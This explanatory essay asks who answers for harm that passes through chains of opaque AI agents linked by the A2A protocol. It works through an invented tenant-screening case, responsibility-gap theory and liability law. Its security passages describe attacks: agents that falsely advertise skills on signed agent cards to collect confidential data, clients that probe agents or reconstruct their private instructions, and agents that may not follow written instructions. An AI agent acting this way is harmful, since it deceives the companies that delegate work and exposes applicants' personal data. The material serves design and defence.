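# Who answers when harm passes through AI agents that nobody can inspect

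## How a task passes through agents run by different organisations

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and acts towards a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to answer customers, read documents and write code, and some of those agents can pass part of their work to agents that other companies run. If faulty work harms someone, that person may face several organisations, each of which saw only its own part of the task. Which of them should explain, pay or take the blame depends partly on law and ethics, and partly on how the agents connect to one another.

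### What an agent is

Most current agents are built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On its own, the model takes in text and produces text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, reserves the word "agent" for systems that repeatedly plan how to make progress, act through the tools available to them and observe the outcome. Ordinary code around the model, which engineers call a harness, turns the model's text into actions such as a database search or an email, and feeds the results back to the model.

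The loop lets an agent change course when a first attempt fails. Because of it, nobody writes out the steps in advance, and two runs of the same task can take different routes. Reid and colleagues add that these agents are unreliable in different ways from people: they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks and often misstate how confident they are.

An agent can give work to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats this as more than splitting up a job, because whoever delegates also assigns authority to act and responsibility for the result. The receiving agent may then pass on all or part of the task, which is called sub-delegation. A delegation chain is the whole sequence of people, organisations and agents that the task passes through.

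### How the handover works

Engineers can connect two agents within one company however they like, but agents run by different companies need a common format. Until recently, each new pairing needed its own custom code. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to supply that format, and two months later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations now back the protocol, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement that it was taking over as host.

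A handover under A2A begins with an agent card, a file in which the supplier of a remote agent describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The agent delegating the task, which the protocol calls the client, fetches one or more of these cards. *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security analysis of this step, describes how the client then copies the supplier's free text from the card into the input of its own language model and uses the output to decide whether to call the remote agent.

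A2A offers little help with that choice. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, Ghumare (2026) says a routing agent reads the card's list of skills before it sends any work, and compares the examples in the list to product copy. The protocol has no standard registry of agents and no fixed meanings for skills, as Ghumare notes in the guide's second part, so either a model or a routing table written by the client's engineers has to match tasks to agents. A provider can sign its card cryptographically to show that nobody has altered it, but the signature doesn't show whether the provider deserves the work.

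Once the client has chosen an agent, it sends a message. The remote agent can reply at once or open a task, which has an identifying number and moves through states such as submitted, working, waiting for more input, completed and failed. The client can ask for the current state, keep a connection open for updates, or leave an address for notifications. At the end it receives the output, such as a document, an image or a table of data, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls an artifact. The client sees only the card, the task's number and states, any messages and the artifact.

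### An invented example: screening tenants

The following case is invented, as are its figures.

A letting company, L, uses an assistant built by company A to process rental applications. The assistant sends each applicant's details to a screening agent run by company B. B's agent needs records about the applicant's past, so it picks a records agent run by company C. It makes this choice at run time (while handling the application), not when engineers designed the system. C's agent returns a record, B's agent returns a screening result, and A's assistant recommends that L accept or refuse the applicant.

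L receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses 1,500. It refuses 100 of those because C confused the applicant with someone else. An officer at L approves every refusal.

So the mix-up affects one application in a hundred and one refusal in fifteen. An officer who signs 1,500 refusals a year, or about six each working day, refuses the wrong person about twice a week. The wrongly refused applicant loses a home, has no contract with A, B or C, and may never learn their names.

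The example is close to what A2A's designers had in mind. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Google's launch post (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025), describes a hiring manager whose agent finds candidates with the help of other specialised agents, and another agent then handles the background checks. It is less clear how much of this happens today. The Agentic AI Foundation lists production uses in finance, supply chains and mobile phones, including Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely set out to build systems of connected agents. The two accounts are compatible because a phone assistant that calls a known app is a fixed pairing that both companies arranged, whereas B's agent chooses C by itself.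 The tenant chain is therefore somewhat ahead of common practice, though A2A already supports every step in it.

### Why the receiving agent stays hidden

Neither L nor A can look inside B's agent, and this is by design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles: agents work together using the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange, and need not reveal their reasoning, their plans or how their tools work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a survey of such protocols, calls this the key architectural choice in A2A. An opaque agent is one whose operator hides its model, instructions, tools and reasoning from whoever gives it work.

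B has a commercial reason to hide its instructions and intermediate steps. It sells its way of judging applicants, and a client who could see both could copy it. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent's intermediate findings may be trade secrets, and that a company in the middle of a chain may not want its client to learn who its supplier is. If A knew that B gets its records from C, A might go straight to C.

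Security is a second reason to keep an agent's internal state hidden, because a detailed view of it helps an attacker, who may be the client, find ways to exploit the agent. The threats Tomašev and colleagues list include clients who send harmless-looking tasks to probe for weaknesses, and clients who send a long series of queries to reconstruct the agent's private instructions or copy its abilities. In the tenant example, an applicant who knew exactly how B evaluates a file could make their own look good enough to pass.

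Privacy law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, can also forbid an operator to reveal the raw data behind a result. In the tenant example, to show that C's agent matched the wrong person, someone would have to compare the applicant with the person whose record it was, and that record is a stranger's personal data. C may therefore have a good reason to withhold the evidence of the mistake.

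The specification does not require agents to share their workings, but two companies can agree to share more. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* predicts that they will have to, because real use calls for fuller records than the protocol alone guarantees. Tomašev and colleagues sympathise with the reasons for secrecy but judge that delegation between AI agents is currently too opaque for robust oversight, partly because an outsider cannot distinguish an incompetent agent from a malicious one. Even a client with access to everything could misread why an agent acted as it did, because the reasoning that a language model writes out does not always match the process that produced its answer.

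Each further handover also hides more of the chain. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) reports that A2A establishes identity separately for each connection and does not carry it through later handovers, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. C's agent receives a request from B's agent with no sign that a letting company is behind it. The recommendation L receives from A's assistant does not show that C was involved, unless the companies have made extra arrangements.

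### Responsibility, liability and accountability

Suppose one of the hundred applicants finds out and asks who is responsible. The question can mean several things.

*Moral responsibility* concerns whether a person is to blame for doing wrong, which normally requires that they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate, which may or may not depend on fault. *Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Different parties can bear each of these. A court might order L to pay although nobody at L did anything blameworthy. An engineer at C who wrote a careless matching rule might deserve blame but never have to explain the rule to anyone outside the company.

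A responsibility gap arises when harm seems to call for someone to answer for it, but no one meets the conditions for doing so. Philosophers sort these gaps by what is missing, which may be a person to blame, a party who must pay or someone who must explain.

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of machines that learn can no longer predict what those machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He thought society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises his view more broadly, saying that the more complex a technology becomes and the less people can control it directly, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible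 for its behaviour.

Matthias's argument only partly fits the tenant example. A crude rule that matches people on surname and date of birth could produce C's mistake without a learning machine, and C's engineers could have predicted that such a rule would sometimes fail. If there is a gap in responsibility here, it comes mostly from the work being split among companies. The agents cannot fill that gap themselves. Reid and colleagues note that no one can sanction an AI system or make it answer for its actions, and conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does.

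### Many hands, some of them unseen

Political theorists studied how responsibility is divided among many people long before software agents existed. Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected both the hierarchical answer, which holds whoever is at the top responsible, and the collective answer, which holds the whole group responsible, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He proposed judging each person separately on two criteria, one causal (whether their conduct contributed to the outcome) and one volitional (whether they acted knowingly and freely). People can offer excuses under either criterion, but an excuse must withstand examination before it relieves anyone of responsibility.

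The method applies well to the tenant chain and shows how many excuses are available. C's staff contributed to the refusal, but may not have known that a record from their agent would decide whether someone got a home. B's staff never chose C for this applicant. A's staff built an assistant that passed on a normal-looking result. The officer at L signed the refusal but could see nothing behind the recommendation. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds the same pattern in systems of agents generally: the agent that hands out the work has nominal authority but can see little of how the others reason, while the agent that does the work has practical control but no information about the wider purpose. In a government department, the chain of command at least settles who bears ultimate responsibility, but four companies linked by software have no common superior.

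Opacity makes a claim of ignorance much easier to make and much harder to test. An inquiry into a ministry's decision can obtain the files and question the clerks, and it will often find that an official who claims not to have known had received the memo. In the tenant chain the ignorance is usually real, because the protocol lets each company work with the next without seeing into it. It therefore matters more whether L should have relied on an arrangement in which its officer could not know about C's error than whether the officer knew.

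When agents choose their delegates at run time, nobody can know in advance who will handle the task. Thompson's officials, by contrast, held their posts before the decision, so an investigator could in principle have listed them beforehand. L cannot check C's record for accuracy before signing up with A, because no one has picked C yet, and the next applicant's details may go to a different company. The choice may also leave no trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates to a second agent, which calls on an outside component that fetches sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request for the data, but not who started the task or that software selected the component at run time. Reid and colleagues describe a related break at company boundaries, where each organisation keeps its own records and no one can combine them. Someone may be responsible in such a case,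 but if nobody can establish who, the applicant is hardly better off than if no one were.

Companies have always bought from suppliers whose own suppliers they could not name. Reid and colleagues note that checking suppliers and keeping audit trails are old disciplines that organisations can extend to agents, but those disciplines depend on a person having selected the supplier and being able to say why. Regulation rests on a similar assumption about roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of the EU's AI Act, argues that the Act divides duties among defined kinds of provider and deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use, here L), and that the outside firms whose tools agents depend on often fit none of the definitions.

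Tomašev and colleagues offer the most optimistic reply. They propose that each party should answer for the whole of the task it accepted, including the parts it passed on, so that it cannot escape responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. A party that suffers a loss claims against the one it dealt with, which then claims against the next. They concede that long chains may still produce an "accountability vacuum", since no one can reasonably expect a user to audit a supplier many steps away. The scheme could work among companies with contracts between them, provided that each can prove where the fault arose. But the refused applicant has no contract with A, B or C, and has to start from a letter sent by L.

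## Working out which kind of gap a chain has

The refused applicant has a letter from L and a loss that nobody has offered to compensate. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for the loss, or perhaps somebody does but the applicant cannot find them. These two cases look the same from outside but call for different remedies, and most of the philosophical writing is about the first.

### Matthias's argument

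*The responsibility gap* starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not part of how a candle is understood to work. The manual, whether written or just understood, gives the user control by describing what the product will do.

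He then argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

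One of his cases is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift improves in the long run, but a system that learns by trial and error must make errors, and nobody could have predicted this one.

The second premise is the weak one because it conflates two predictions. The manufacturer could not have known that this executive would be stranded, but could have known that somebody would be. Matthias dismisses this point in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not guarantee against errors. That seems too quick. Surgeons and drivers answer for kinds of harm they could foresee without knowing who would be harmed, and negligence law generally requires no more than that. In another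 footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

In the tenant chain, L could learn the error rate without inspecting any agent. One refusal in fifteen is a mix-up. If L thoroughly rechecked 45 randomly chosen refusals by hand, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mix-up. It still would not know which company caused the mistake, but it could no longer call the harm unforeseeable.

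Matthias also says he will mostly treat moral responsibility and legal liability together, so an argument about who deserves blame also has to serve as an argument about who must pay.

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes kinds of gap that Matthias treated together. On their account, he described a *culpability gap*, in which something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They imagine a crash involving a partly automated car. One company built the car, a second supplied the digital systems and a third the learning component. Other drivers' data shaped the car's behaviour, and public agencies set the standards and licensed the driver. Each of them may be able to say truthfully that they could not have predicted or prevented the crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that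 people who can count on such an excuse have less reason to take care.

A *moral accountability gap* exists when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain the diagnosis to a patient, and L's officer is in the same position with an applicant. A supplier's secrecy can cause this gap as easily as machine learning can.

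The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe citizens an explanation. When software takes over casework, discretion moves from the official who met the citizen to programmers and data analysts, often at a private contractor. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention American states where contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. L is a private company, so its chain has no such gap, but a council that rented out its housing through the same agents would have one.

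Their fourth gap, the *active responsibility gap*, arises before any harm. It exists when the people who build or use a system do not see that preventing harm is their job, or see it but lack the training or freedom to act. Their example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its side effects are not her concern. The other gaps in a chain may well begin with this one. C's engineers can assume that B checks the records it buys, while B's engineers assume that a records company has already checked them.

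The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. A law that made L pay every wrongly refused applicant would compensate them, but the officer would still be unable to explain the refusals. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call excessive faith in such laws "legal solutionism", and they are equally wary of the hope that more explainable software will solve everything. They propose designing the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and abilities, but they only sketch how to do this.

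### Is there a gap, and is it always bad?

Daniel Tigard denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as a dilemma. Either we can trace the harm to a human being, who is then responsible, or we cannot, in which case nobody is a fitting target and the demand for one is misplaced. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp reach a similar conclusion in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). They argue that some harms are blameless and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when someone has built a machine whose level of risk is morally unacceptable.

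Tigard's dilemma works well against the idea that someone must always be to blame, but it is less useful to an applicant who has lost a home. Even if nobody is a fitting target for blame, the applicant may still be owed an explanation or money, and the dilemma's second horn doesn't rule out either claim. The first horn also assumes that someone can do the tracing, which a chain of opaque agents prevents.

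Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute a more moderate position to Simpson and Müller, who accept that gaps exist but question why they should trouble us. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. It could accept the same from AI, provided that failures are as rare as technology allows and no individual bears an undue share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have a settled idea of reasonable care for bridges, whereas the dispute about AI is largely over what reasonable care would be. This reply has force for B's agent but much less for C's matching of names to records, which clerks did long before computers.

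Other philosophers accept that nobody may be at fault and argue that someone should take responsibility anyway. Kiener (2025) builds a theory around a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he shrugged and drove on. Kiener holds that people can be answerable without being to blame, and that they can make themselves answerable by declaring it, much as they bind themselves by a promise. They then owe the victim an explanation, perhaps an apology, and steps to prevent a repetition. People cannot make themselves blameworthy by declaration, because blame requires an actual fault. Only people who had some part in building or using the system can take on this duty, since a stranger's apology would mean little.

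Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that designers are ethically required to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not blameworthy for the harm.

People may decline to take responsibility. Kiener's remedy is to make answerability a condition of holding certain positions, so L could appoint a manager who answers for every refusal. Because the agents are opaque, the manager could promise the applicant an explanation but would have little to put in it unless A, B and C had agreed to supply the facts. Taking responsibility in Kiener's sense also does not compensate the applicant.

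Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. In his view, some choices are tragic because two obligations conflict and sacrificing either one leaves a moral stain. The standard example is a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. People cope by pretending the choice was easy, by handing it to somebody else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Handing it to a machine may do less harm than handing it to a colleague, who would then suffer instead, but only if we don't look for someone to blame afterwards. He limits this claim to some cases and adds that some automated systems increase the burden.

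L does face small tragic choices, for example when two equally good applicants need the same flat. But confusing an applicant with a stranger was not one of them, because no one had to sacrifice one duty to another.

### How a group can leave no one responsible

Formal work tries to establish when a responsibility void can arise. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees set three conditions for individual responsibility. The person must have been capable of acting as a moral agent, their action must have contributed to the outcome, and they must have had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing. They take the last condition to depend on whether another option would have made a contribution less likely. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), they argued that ordinary committees can reach outcomes for which no member meets every condition.

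For example, suppose company B must send birth dates to company C, and each must choose day-month or month-day order without knowing the other's choice. If they choose different orders, C reads 4 March as 3 April and returns a stranger's record. Two of the four combinations cause a mix-up, and whichever order a company picks, it has an even chance of contributing to one. When a mix-up happens, both companies have contributed to the harm, but neither is responsible because neither had a safer option.

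The void disappears if B can ask C which order it uses, because asking is a safer option. Companies that talk to each other can therefore nearly always avoid it. A void is more plausible between two agents that first made contact a second ago, but even then someone decided to connect them without a shared format.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim something much stronger about groups of people and AI agents. They set four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

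- *Attributability*: only those who causally contributed get a share.
- *Foreseeability*: nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome, given what they knew and did.
- *Non-vacuity*: at least one share is large enough to matter.
- *Completeness*: the shares add up to one.

The theorem covers groups that contain a feedback loop running through at least one human and one AI agent. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each agent two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how far it forms beliefs the supervisor does not share, and multiply them. Λ is the lowest product in the loop, and n is the number of members, human and artificial, in the smallest such loop. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, no division of responsibility meets all four conditions.

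In the proof, some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only those members can bear responsibility for them. According to the paper, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no member's share can exceed that figure. The shares then total at most n(1 − Λ), but completeness requires them to total 1. In a loop of three with Λ at 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility belonging to no one. The paper's model of a trading firm, which also has a loop of three, has Λ at 0.621, just below the threshold of 0.667. The paper also tests the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledges that this checks whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes any real system.

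The theorem does not apply to the tenant chain as it stands, because work flows only from the agents to L's officer. The paper considers a full division possible at any level of autonomy when no loop runs through a human. If A's assistant adapted to the officer's approvals while still handling the application, the assistant and the officer would form a loop with a threshold of 0.5.

One step of the proof is doubtful. It derives the cap on foresight from how little each member knows about the agents' private reasoning. But someone who knows nothing about how an outcome comes about can still easily foresee it if it occurs 99 times in 100. The main bound leaves out this base rate, although a formula in the paper's appendix includes it.

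The conditions are stricter than morality or law. If someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins it and fires it at a stranger, they can foresee the death with a probability of one in six. Under the foreseeability condition, they bear at most a sixth of the responsibility for it, and nobody bears the rest. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the example involves neither a loop nor an AI agent. The law departs from the condition too. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) distinguishes liability based on fault from liability based on who could prevent a harm or who benefits from an activity. An employer can be liable for an employee's act without being at fault.

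Completeness, the requirement that all of the responsibility have an owner, is no safer an assumption. Two people who plan a murder together are each fully to blame for it, so blame is not a fixed quantity to divide between them. Courts can likewise order each of several wrongdoers to pay the whole loss, though the victim collects it only once. Some harms are also accidents, and Matthias observes that when a rover on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we do not blame the technician steering it from Earth, and society bears the cost. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that if only part of the responsibility needs an owner, the threshold rises but does not disappear. They also accept that the impossibility no longer arises if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

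A useful warning about consistency survives. Anyone who excuses people for harms they could not foresee, and also insists that individuals answer in full for every harm, will eventually meet a case where they cannot do both. That is a reason to give up one of the demands, and the law has long made exceptions to both.

### A procedure for finding the gap

A practical method can start from the conditions that these arguments share. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) offers a precedent for software teams. In its method, analysts describe what the AI component does and who deals with it, look for places where someone's responsibility exceeds their knowledge or control, and write a human oversight requirement to fix each one. In a trial against a standard method, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average scores on six of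 seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real industrial project.

Someone investigating a harm that passed through a chain of companies needs to ask two more questions, one about proof and one about money. They can ask the following questions, in order, about each party in the chain.

| Question | What is missing if the answer is no | Remedy that fits |
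|---|---|---|
| Could this party have changed the outcome? | Control | Give someone the power to limit or stop the agent, or do not delegate the task |
| Could it have known that harm of this kind was likely? | Foresight | Testing, monitoring and reports of errors; for harm already done, liability without fault |
| Did it take less care than it should have? | Fault | Payment by whoever runs or profits from the activity, insurance, and a person who agrees to answer for the outcome |
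| Can the injured person prove this? | Evidence | Records, duties to disclose them, or a rule that makes each company disprove its part |
| Can the party pay? | A solvent defendant | Compulsory insurance, guarantees, or a claim against another party in the chain |

If the answer to the first three questions is yes for even one party, the chain has no culpability gap, however it looks to the victim. Proof comes fourth because there has to be something to prove, but an injured person faces that problem first and usually cannot answer the earlier questions. An organisation can do better by working through the table before it adopts a chain, imagining a particular failure and assuming it knows all the facts.

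C had control because its engineers wrote the rule that matches applicants to records. Suppose this was the crude rule mentioned earlier, based on surname and date of birth alone. If 10,000 adults share a surname and their birth dates are spread evenly over sixty years, more than one in three of them has the same date of birth as another. C could have worked that out with a calculator. It could also have compared first names and past addresses, or flagged doubtful matches. Leaving out such checks is ordinary carelessness that a records office could also have committed with paper files.

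C's conduct therefore passes the first three tests, but the chain fails the fourth. The applicant knows about L, L knows about A, and neither has any record of C. Until somebody finds C, nobody can tell whether it could pay a hundred claims a year.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* distinguishes between missing evidence, diffused responsibility, decisions whose logic nobody can reconstruct, and what it calls feedback failure, where news of bad outcomes does not reach those overseeing the system in time. The tenant chain has both missing evidence and feedback failure. No applicant ever traces a mistake to C, so C gets no complaints and its staff can go on believing that the rule works.

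C may not be the only one at fault. B built an agent that picks suppliers at run time, and whether that was careless depends on what the agent checks before it picks. L could have rechecked those 45 refusals. Custers and colleagues describe a type of liability gap in which several parties may be liable and all of them escape by blaming one another. They suggest presuming that each party involved is liable unless it can show that it owed no duty of care, which would move the burden of proof from the applicant to the companies.

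Making L liable without fault would also spare the applicant the search, since L is the only company named on the letter. But L would then need the missing records to recover the money from C. Without them, L would pay for a hundred mix-ups a year, and C would have no reason to change its rule.

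## Mapping the chain and what each party controls

Nobody can ask who had control, foresight or fault without knowing who took part. A company can find out most of this before anything goes wrong by drawing a map of the chain. The map is a table with a row for every party, including people who never agreed to take part, such as the applicant. For each party, the person drawing the map fills in:

1. what it controls, meaning what it could change, stop or undo
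2. what it can see of the other parties and their work
3. which errors it could make, and whether an injured outsider could discover them
4. who handles the task next, and whether a person fixed that in advance or software chooses at run time.

Whoever maps the chain starts with their own company, asks each supplier to name its suppliers, and writes "unknown" where nobody can answer. An unknown party still needs a row, because leaving it out makes the chain look shorter and safer than it is.

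### Nine kinds of party

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, offers a good starting list. More than twenty members of Singapore's legal community, from government, universities and companies, drew up a table of nine kinds of actor to guide their discussions. They call it a working document and not their final position. This is a shortened version, in which "orchestration" means coordinating the steps of a longer task:

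| Actor | Controls | Does not control | Errors it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on use | How others adapt, prompt and use the model | Biased or incorrect training data; weak filters |
| Tooling provider | How a tool works and who may access it | When an agent calls the tool, and in what context | Faulty code; excessive permissions; outages |
| Platform provider | Terms of use; which models and apps it hosts | What customers build and how they use it | Hosting harmful apps; turning a customer's instructions into the wrong agent |
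| Orchestration provider | Software that routes steps to models and tools | The workflow, tools and data a user connects | Faulty routing; carrying on after a critical failure |
| Orchestration operator | Daily settings, approval thresholds, monitoring, pausing | The underlying model's behaviour | Permissions that are too broad; poorly trained staff |
| System provider | The agent's design, instructions and tools | How the deployer relies on it; the deployer's data | Design flaws |
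| Deployer | Permissions, purpose, human oversight | Design flaws; outages in outside tools | Using the agent for the wrong task; failing to monitor it |
| End user | Prompts, approvals, reliance on the output | Design flaws; outages in outside tools | Accepting output without a required check |
| Injured outsider | Very little, beyond challenging the decision | The whole supply chain | Supplying wrong information |

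Control and knowledge tend to lie with different parties. IMDA's group observed that model developers do the most to shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about where others will use it. Deployers know how the agent is used and what the risks are, but can do much less to change the model. L knows that someone can lose a home because of a wrong record, but the developer of the model inside C's agent may not know that anyone uses it to look up tenants.

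In the tenant chain, L is the deployer, its officer is an end user and A is a system provider. B and C are harder to place because the table describes the layers of a single system, while the chain connects several. A, B and C each have their own model developer, tools and settings, so a thorough mapping covers the nine rows once for each agent. The same party may appear more than once. If B's and C's agents run on the same model, a weakness in that model could both cause a mistake at C and stop B's agent from noticing it.

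IMDA's table has no column for what each party can see or for how it picks the next one. With those columns added, a map of the tenant chain looks like this:

| Party | Controls | Sees | Possible error | Next party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Whether to use the assistant; every refusal | A's recommendation | Approving a refusal that nobody checked | A, fixed by contract |
| A | The assistant's design and its choice of screening agent | B's card and result | Presenting B's result as more certain than it is | B, fixed in advance |
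| B | How its agent judges applicants and picks suppliers | The applicant's details; C's card and record | Using a record without checking whose it is | C, chosen at run time |
| C | The rule that matches people to records | B's request | Returning a stranger's record | Unknown |
| Applicant | The details on the form | L's letter | Misspelling a name or address | None |

The "Sees" column shows that B is the only company that holds both the applicant's details and the record C returned, so only B could compare them. A and L receive only a conclusion. If L could ask for one extra safeguard, it should ask A to make B check that each record belongs to the applicant.

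### What an agent card states

Before B's agent sends C any work, its main source of information is C's agent card. According to *We Have All the Cards*, version 1.0 of A2A defines fourteen fields for a card and requires eight of them.

The *name* and *description* are free text. The *skills* field lists what the agent offers, and each skill has its own name and description, with optional tags and sample requests. *Supported interfaces* gives the web address where clients send work (the endpoint) and the technical format to use there. There is also a *version* number, and the *default input modes* and *default output modes* specify whether the agent takes and returns text, images or something else. The eighth compulsory field, *capabilities*, covers technical features, such as whether the agent can stream updates, rather than how competent it is. In a sample card from the Agentic AI Foundation,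 the agent has one skill, saying hi, and can stream updates but cannot send push notifications.

The optional fields hold an icon, a link to documentation, two entries on authentication (how a client must prove its identity), any signatures, and the *provider*, meaning the organisation behind the agent. A card can therefore meet the protocol's requirements without naming any company. The provider field is the most useful of these to anyone who later needs to find out who answers for the agent, and L could require its chain to use only agents whose cards include it.

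No field names the model behind the agent, its subcontractors, its error rate or who pays for its mistakes. C could put these facts in its description, or companies could agree on extra fields through A2A's extensions. But a supplier's claims about its own accuracy may be unsupported unless someone checks them. *We Have All the Cards* gives "94.7% accuracy" as an example of an unsupported figure that a dishonest supplier could use to win work. The protocol also doesn't settle who pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, notes that A2A has no means of attaching obligations to the legal person behind an agent. Companies have to do that by contract, and they may not have one if their agents have only just met.

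Public cards are still rare. *We Have All the Cards* searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, though this kind of search misses companies that share their agents' addresses privately.

### What a signature on the card proves

A provider signs a card by using a secret key to compute a code from the card's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact card. If an attacker changed the endpoint on C's card to send applicants' details elsewhere, the signature would no longer match, and B's agent could refuse to proceed.

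A signature does not prove that an agent has the skills listed on its card, so a dishonest provider can sign false claims. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes an attack in which a fully compliant agent falsely advertises skills in a sensitive field so that a client selects it and sends it confidential data. A dishonest records company with a validly signed card could collect applicants' personal details this way.

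B's agent also needs to know whose key it is using. If it takes the public key from an address written in the card, an impostor can supply both the card and the key. *A2ABreak* proposes that an independent body vouch for an agent's skills, and that clients get that body's keys from a source they chose beforehand. This would give B a better reason to trust C's card, although the paper accepts that the body would not be vouching for how the agent behaves once running.

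B also cannot check afterwards what C's agent did. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a message format meant to solve this problem, finds that A2A gives the receiver no independent way to check a statement about what the sender did. If C's agent reports that it compared the applicant's past addresses with those on the record, B can ask C for evidence, but the protocol won't produce any.

### The accountability horizon

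In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), the researchers Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh study systems that several companies produce together, with data flowing between them. They use the term *accountability horizon* for the point in such a chain beyond which an organisation cannot see who does what. (Tibebu and Shemtaga's paper has the same name but deals with a different problem.)

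In the tenant chain, each company can see only the companies it deals with directly. It can see further by requiring its suppliers to name their own suppliers. But when software picks the supplier at run time, there may be no name to give in advance, so the company has to decide how much freedom that software should have. It can forbid sub-delegation, approve a list of delegates, or allow any delegate as long as it receives notice.

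Forbidding sub-delegation gives the most complete map. But B would then need its own records, or L would have to buy them and pass them to B, and either could cost more than using C. The ban should cover passing work to any other company, not just to another "agent". Otherwise, C could offer the same service as an ordinary database search, and the mix-ups would continue.

With an approved list, B's agent still chooses at run time, but only among companies that somebody has examined. L or A can ask each company how it matches people to records and remove any that are careless. But new suppliers have to wait for approval, and applicants have to wait if no listed company is available. B should enforce the list with ordinary code that blocks every other address, since an agent might not follow a written instruction. If cards are signed, that code can also confirm that a card comes from a listed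 company.

EU data protection law already combines permission with notice. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client may bring in another processor only with the client's written permission. If that permission is general, the company must announce any change of processor beforehand so that the client can object. This works well when suppliers change a few times a year. An agent that may pick a different supplier for every application can give notice only as it acts, which leaves no time to object. L would receive 10,000 notices a year, or about forty every working day, and nobody would read them. The notices would still help after a complaint, because L could find C's name in the applicant's file.

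For records agents, L should want a list, because mistakes are serious and there are probably few enough suppliers to examine them all. Notice is enough where errors are minor and easy to spot, such as when an agent converts a document to another format. L has no contract with B, so it can impose either rule only by having A include it in A's contract with B.

### The PocketOS incident

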